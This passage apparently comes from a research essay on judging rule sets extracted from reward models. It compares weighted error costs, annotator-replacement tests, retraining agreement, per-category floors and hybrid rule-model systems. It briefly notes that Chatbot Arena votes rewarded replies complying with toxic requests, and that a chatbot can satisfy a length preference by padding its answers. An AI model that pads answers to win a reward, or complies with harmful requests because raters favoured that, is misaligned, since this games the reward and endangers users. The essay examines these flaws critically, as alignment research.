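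| | Agreement | Ordinary disagreements | Serious disagreements | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99% | 20 | 80 | 8,020 |
| Y | 95% | 498 | 2 | 698 |

The rule set with 99% agreement does more than eleven times as much harm as the other when a serious disagreement has a weight of 100. The two totals are equal when a serious disagreement weighs about six times as much as an ordinary one, and the rule set with 99% agreement does more harm at any higher weight.

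This calculation assumes that the model is right whenever the two disagree. Someone deciding whether to replace the model should count disagreements in which the rules are right as a benefit. If only the rules are right on a share $a_k$ of the pairs of kind $k$, and only the model on a share $b_k$, the change in harm from switching to the rules is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, c_k\,(b_k - a_k).$$

If X were right on 60 of its 80 serious disagreements, switching to it would correct 60 serious mistakes and add 20, so those disagreements would favor adopting X even though they had made it look dangerous.

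Deciding how much worse one kind of error is than another is a value judgment. A developer who treats a dangerous answer as 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake has made that moral judgment before reading any of the extracted rules. Publishing the break-even ratio, which is six here, helps because a reader who rejects the figure of 100 may still agree that the true ratio is above six.

### As much agreement as between two people

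Since people disagree with each other, it may seem unfair to expect closer agreement from the rules. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that there is no established yes-or-no criterion for replacing human annotators with a language model, and propose one. At least three people and the model label 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining people. The model wins if it reliably does at least as well as the person, after an allowance for its lower cost. It passes if it wins against at least half of the people, though Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

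In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. They draw several human labels for each item, replace one with the language model's label, and measure how much disagreement among the labels rises. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt.

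A rule set and its executor could take the same test, but it may be easier to pass than it sounds. In a panel of three, two of the three comparisons between labels involve the rules. Suppose two people disagree on a share $d$ of preference pairs, and the rules disagree with a person on a share $e$. Swapping in the rules changes the panel's average disagreement from $d$ to $(d+2e)/3$. If this may be at most $1.1d$, then

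$$e \le 1.15\,d.$$

(Correcting for chance doesn't affect this if the replies come in random order.) When two people disagree on 30% of pairs, the rules may therefore disagree with a person on 34.5%.

The test is easier to pass when people agree less with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend it only if chance-corrected agreement between people is at least 0.2, which for preference pairs means that two people agree on at least 60%. At that minimum, and with enough data, rules that matched a person on only 55% of pairs could pass, even though the best possible predictor would match between 60% and 72%.

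The test also treats human mistakes and the rules' mistakes as equivalent. If five people each make independent mistakes on 10% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on less than 1% of pairs. But a rule set that is wrong on 10% of pairs makes the same mistakes every time a developer runs it.

High average agreement can also hide disagreement with a minority. Imagine that 90% of people always prefer blunt criticism of their writing and 10% always prefer gentle criticism. Two random people agree 82% of the time, but the rule "prefer blunt criticism" matches a random person 90% of the time. The rule does better than a human annotator would, even though it's wrong for the minority every time. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test while failing to match a smaller group, and propose running the test separately within each group.

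### As much agreement as between two retrainings

The equivalent benchmark for fidelity is how often the reward model agrees with a second copy trained on the same preference pairs from a different random start. If the two copies agree on 92% of new pairs, the developer would presumably have accepted either one. A requirement that the rules match one copy on 98% would force them to reproduce chance effects of its training.

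Rules that match a model on 92% of pairs may not be as good as a retrained copy of the model that also matches it on 92%. Suppose the copy and the rules each disagree with the model on 80 of 1,000 pairs. If 70 of the rules' disagreements fall on pairs where the copy also disagrees with the model, the rules match the model on 98.9% of the 920 pairs where the model and copy agree. If none do, the rules match it on 91.3% of those pairs, and all their disagreements are on pairs where retraining made no difference. Researchers should therefore train several copies and score the rules on the pairs where all the copies agree.

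Even then, the copies share their training data. If annotators favoured long replies, every copy will probably favour them too, and rules that ignored length would score worse on this benchmark.

### A floor for each serious kind of case

A developer could instead set a minimum score for each kind of case in which mistakes are serious, such as 99% each for requests about weapons and messages from people in crisis. Rule set X, which disagreed with the model on 40% of serious pairs, would fail. This benchmark catches errors that are obscured by averaging in the other two, so it is probably the best choice for a developer who can use only one of the three.

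By the rule of three, showing that a score is at least 99% takes about 300 pairs of that kind with no mistakes. Even a score of 99% may not be enough. If serious pairs make up 2% of cases and each mistake on them does 1,000 units of harm, a 1% error rate on them adds an average of 0.2 units of harm per case. That is four times the harm from one-unit mistakes on 5% of cases. More serious kinds of cases therefore need a higher floor, and testing for it takes more pairs.

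Floors protect only against dangers that somebody has listed. If the reward model might be wrong about a kind of case, rules that match it closely could be wrong too, so the floor for that kind of case has to be on accuracy rather than fidelity.

### Equal agreement, different values

Rules can pass all these tests and still state the wrong values. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that replies emphasising sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate. They read the pairs, and the reason seemed to be that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. It seems less likely that the annotators didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

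Two rules fit these choices equally well:

- Avoid bringing up the environment.
- Avoid bringing up things the user didn't ask about.

The two rules pick the same reply whenever the other reply gives environmental advice in answer to an unrelated question. If a user asks how to cut a household's emissions, the first rule favours a reply that avoids the subject and the second doesn't. Without questions like that one, the evidence would fit both rules, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

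The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most methods require the simple model to agree with the original only on a finite set of cases. This agreement doesn't restrict what the extracted rules do on other cases.

A single well-chosen question might separate the two rules about the environment, which collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't do. A researcher could extract several rule sets with similar scores, run them all on a large pool of unlabelled pairs, and ask people to judge the pairs on which the rule sets differ. If the goal is fidelity, the reward model can judge them instead. These judgments settle the choice between the rule sets tested, though a rule set that nobody extracted might fit just as well.

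### A faithful rule that few would adopt

A rule can also describe people's choices correctly and still be a bad guide to what a chatbot should do. Movva and colleagues found that in votes from the site Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points after accounting for length. No other feature in that dataset had a larger effect. In the pairs that showed the feature most strongly, one reply correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the reply that didn't refuse.

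An accurate constitution for this dataset would include something like "prefer replies that comply, even with toxic requests", which few developers would adopt. Many people would have similar doubts about the rule that gives criminals less protection from self-driving cars, though it also describes real choices.

Some of the effect may come from needless refusals, which people have good reason to dislike. But visitors also disfavoured replies that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points, and this effect was the same after the researchers removed pairs containing explicit refusals. These preferences also depend on the judges and the setting. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points.

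Movva and colleagues reversed the visitors' choices on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusals and trained a reward model on the new labels. They meant the new labels to agree less with what visitors chose. The model's accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss on other abilities.

A rule set that matched the original reward model's choices on 99% of those safety questions could be right on at most 9.9% of them, so high fidelity does not guarantee correct choices.

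### When people edit the rules

One way to find out whether people endorse a rule is to show it to them and let them change it. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, published in July 2026. Each participant made 20 choices, and after each one, two of the three groups saw statements of what the model had inferred, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could affirm or remove each statement, and the other could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

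The researchers compared a model that used these edits with one that used only the choices. They report accuracy on held-out choices at two settings, one tuned afterwards on other participants and one used live during the experiment. Participants also said which model's summary of their preferences they liked better. Positive scores indicate a preference for the summary from the model that used their edits.

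| Type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned | Accuracy gain, live | Preference for edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

Participants preferred the edited summaries every time, and most strongly for films, where the edits helped prediction least. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out this mismatch between preference and accuracy for one of the film groups. It looks more general in the live results, because participants saw summaries from the live settings, where only one of the four accuracy gains was significant.

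People may prefer the edited summary because they helped write it. Or their edits may express standards they hold but don't always follow, and then the edited summary could be the better specification even if it predicts their choices no better. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask participants to judge the summaries again some weeks later, without saying which one included their edits.

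### What people say they value and what they reward

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared stated priorities with ratings in the PRISM dataset. The 1,396 participants first said how much they valued seven attributes of a reply, including safety, creativity and factual accuracy. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100.

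If people rate by their stated priorities, those who put safety first should reward safe replies more than other people do. Whether the ratings showed this pattern depended on how the researchers measured each attribute. They first used simple properties of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases. A one-standard-deviation increase in a person's priority raised the weight on the matching property by an average of 0.09 rating points across the seven attributes, which was indistinguishable from zero. When they instead used other participants' impressions of the model that had written the reply, the average effect was 0.93 points and clearly positive. This effect disappeared when they matched each priority with impressions of a different attribute, so participants weren't just rewarding models that were good at everything.

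The first result is weak evidence that people misreport their values, because most of the text measures barely tracked the impressions they were supposed to represent. The impressions are also limited, because they describe whole models instead of individual replies, and models that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on the others.

Features that the survey never mentioned affected ratings at least as much as the text measures of the seven attributes did. Length had the largest effect, with a one-standard-deviation increase adding 5.6 points to a reply's rating. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual, so "prefer factual replies" and "prefer longer replies" may describe many of the same choices. They are still very different specifications, because a chatbot can follow the second by padding its answers.

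Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this weight. Anyone who wants people to approve a rule about length should probably ask them about length specifically, not just about their general priorities.

Extracting a separate rule set for each person would be difficult. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, using each half of their conversations separately. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. The typical participant had only six conversations, and simulations showed that real differences of the estimated size would produce correlations about this low. People did differ consistently in how they weighted length. But with so few conversations, two lists of values extracted from the same person could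 differ completely even if that person had not changed their mind.

### The case for accepting imperfect rules

People can find mistakes in written rules, argue about them and correct them. Rudin argues that in criminal justice, a readable model makes it easier to detect and debate bias and to notice faulty inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one. But a defendant can check a rule about age and past crimes without help.

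This matters more the longer the rules stay in use. Suppose the rules cause 20% more harm than the reward model at first, and each yearly review removes a tenth of the remaining harm. After two reviews, they cause 3% less harm than the model, if nobody has improved the model by then. Slightly lower accuracy at first could be worth accepting to make such reviews possible.

The argument depends on the written rules controlling the decisions. If a language model is meant to apply the rules but mostly follows its own preferences, people could get a rule changed through public debate and find that the chatbot's behaviour hardly changes. Reversing one rule at a time would show whether correcting a rule changes the behaviour.

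### The case for keeping the learned model

A learned model can reflect considerations that nobody wrote down. Suppose the user whose landlord kept the deposit also mentions that the landlord has been letting himself in at night. Rules about practical steps and sympathy don't cover this, but a reward model trained on many thousands of conversations might score a reply higher if it deals with the user's safety first.

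The PRISM results support this argument, because a list based only on the survey's seven attributes would have omitted features that people reward.

But a developer who keeps the model also keeps any preference for padding or dislike of justified refusals, unless someone finds and removes it. Movva and colleagues could correct the refusal labels only because they had first extracted a description of the preference. Imperfect rules can therefore help a developer who keeps the model.

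*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a middle option, hybrid systems in which readable rules decide some cases and a black-box model decides the rest. Suppose again that 2% of pairs are serious, and that a mistake adds 100 units of loss on a serious pair and 1 unit on any other pair.

| Who decides | Errors, ordinary pairs | Errors, serious pairs | Harm per pair |
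|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 30% | 5% | 0.39 |
| Reward model | 24% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Rules for serious pairs, model for the rest | 24% | 5% | 0.34 |

The hybrid does the least harm, but people could check the reasons for only 2% of its decisions. It also has to identify the serious pairs. If it misclassified a fifth of them as ordinary and left them to the model, it would lose its advantage over using the rules alone.
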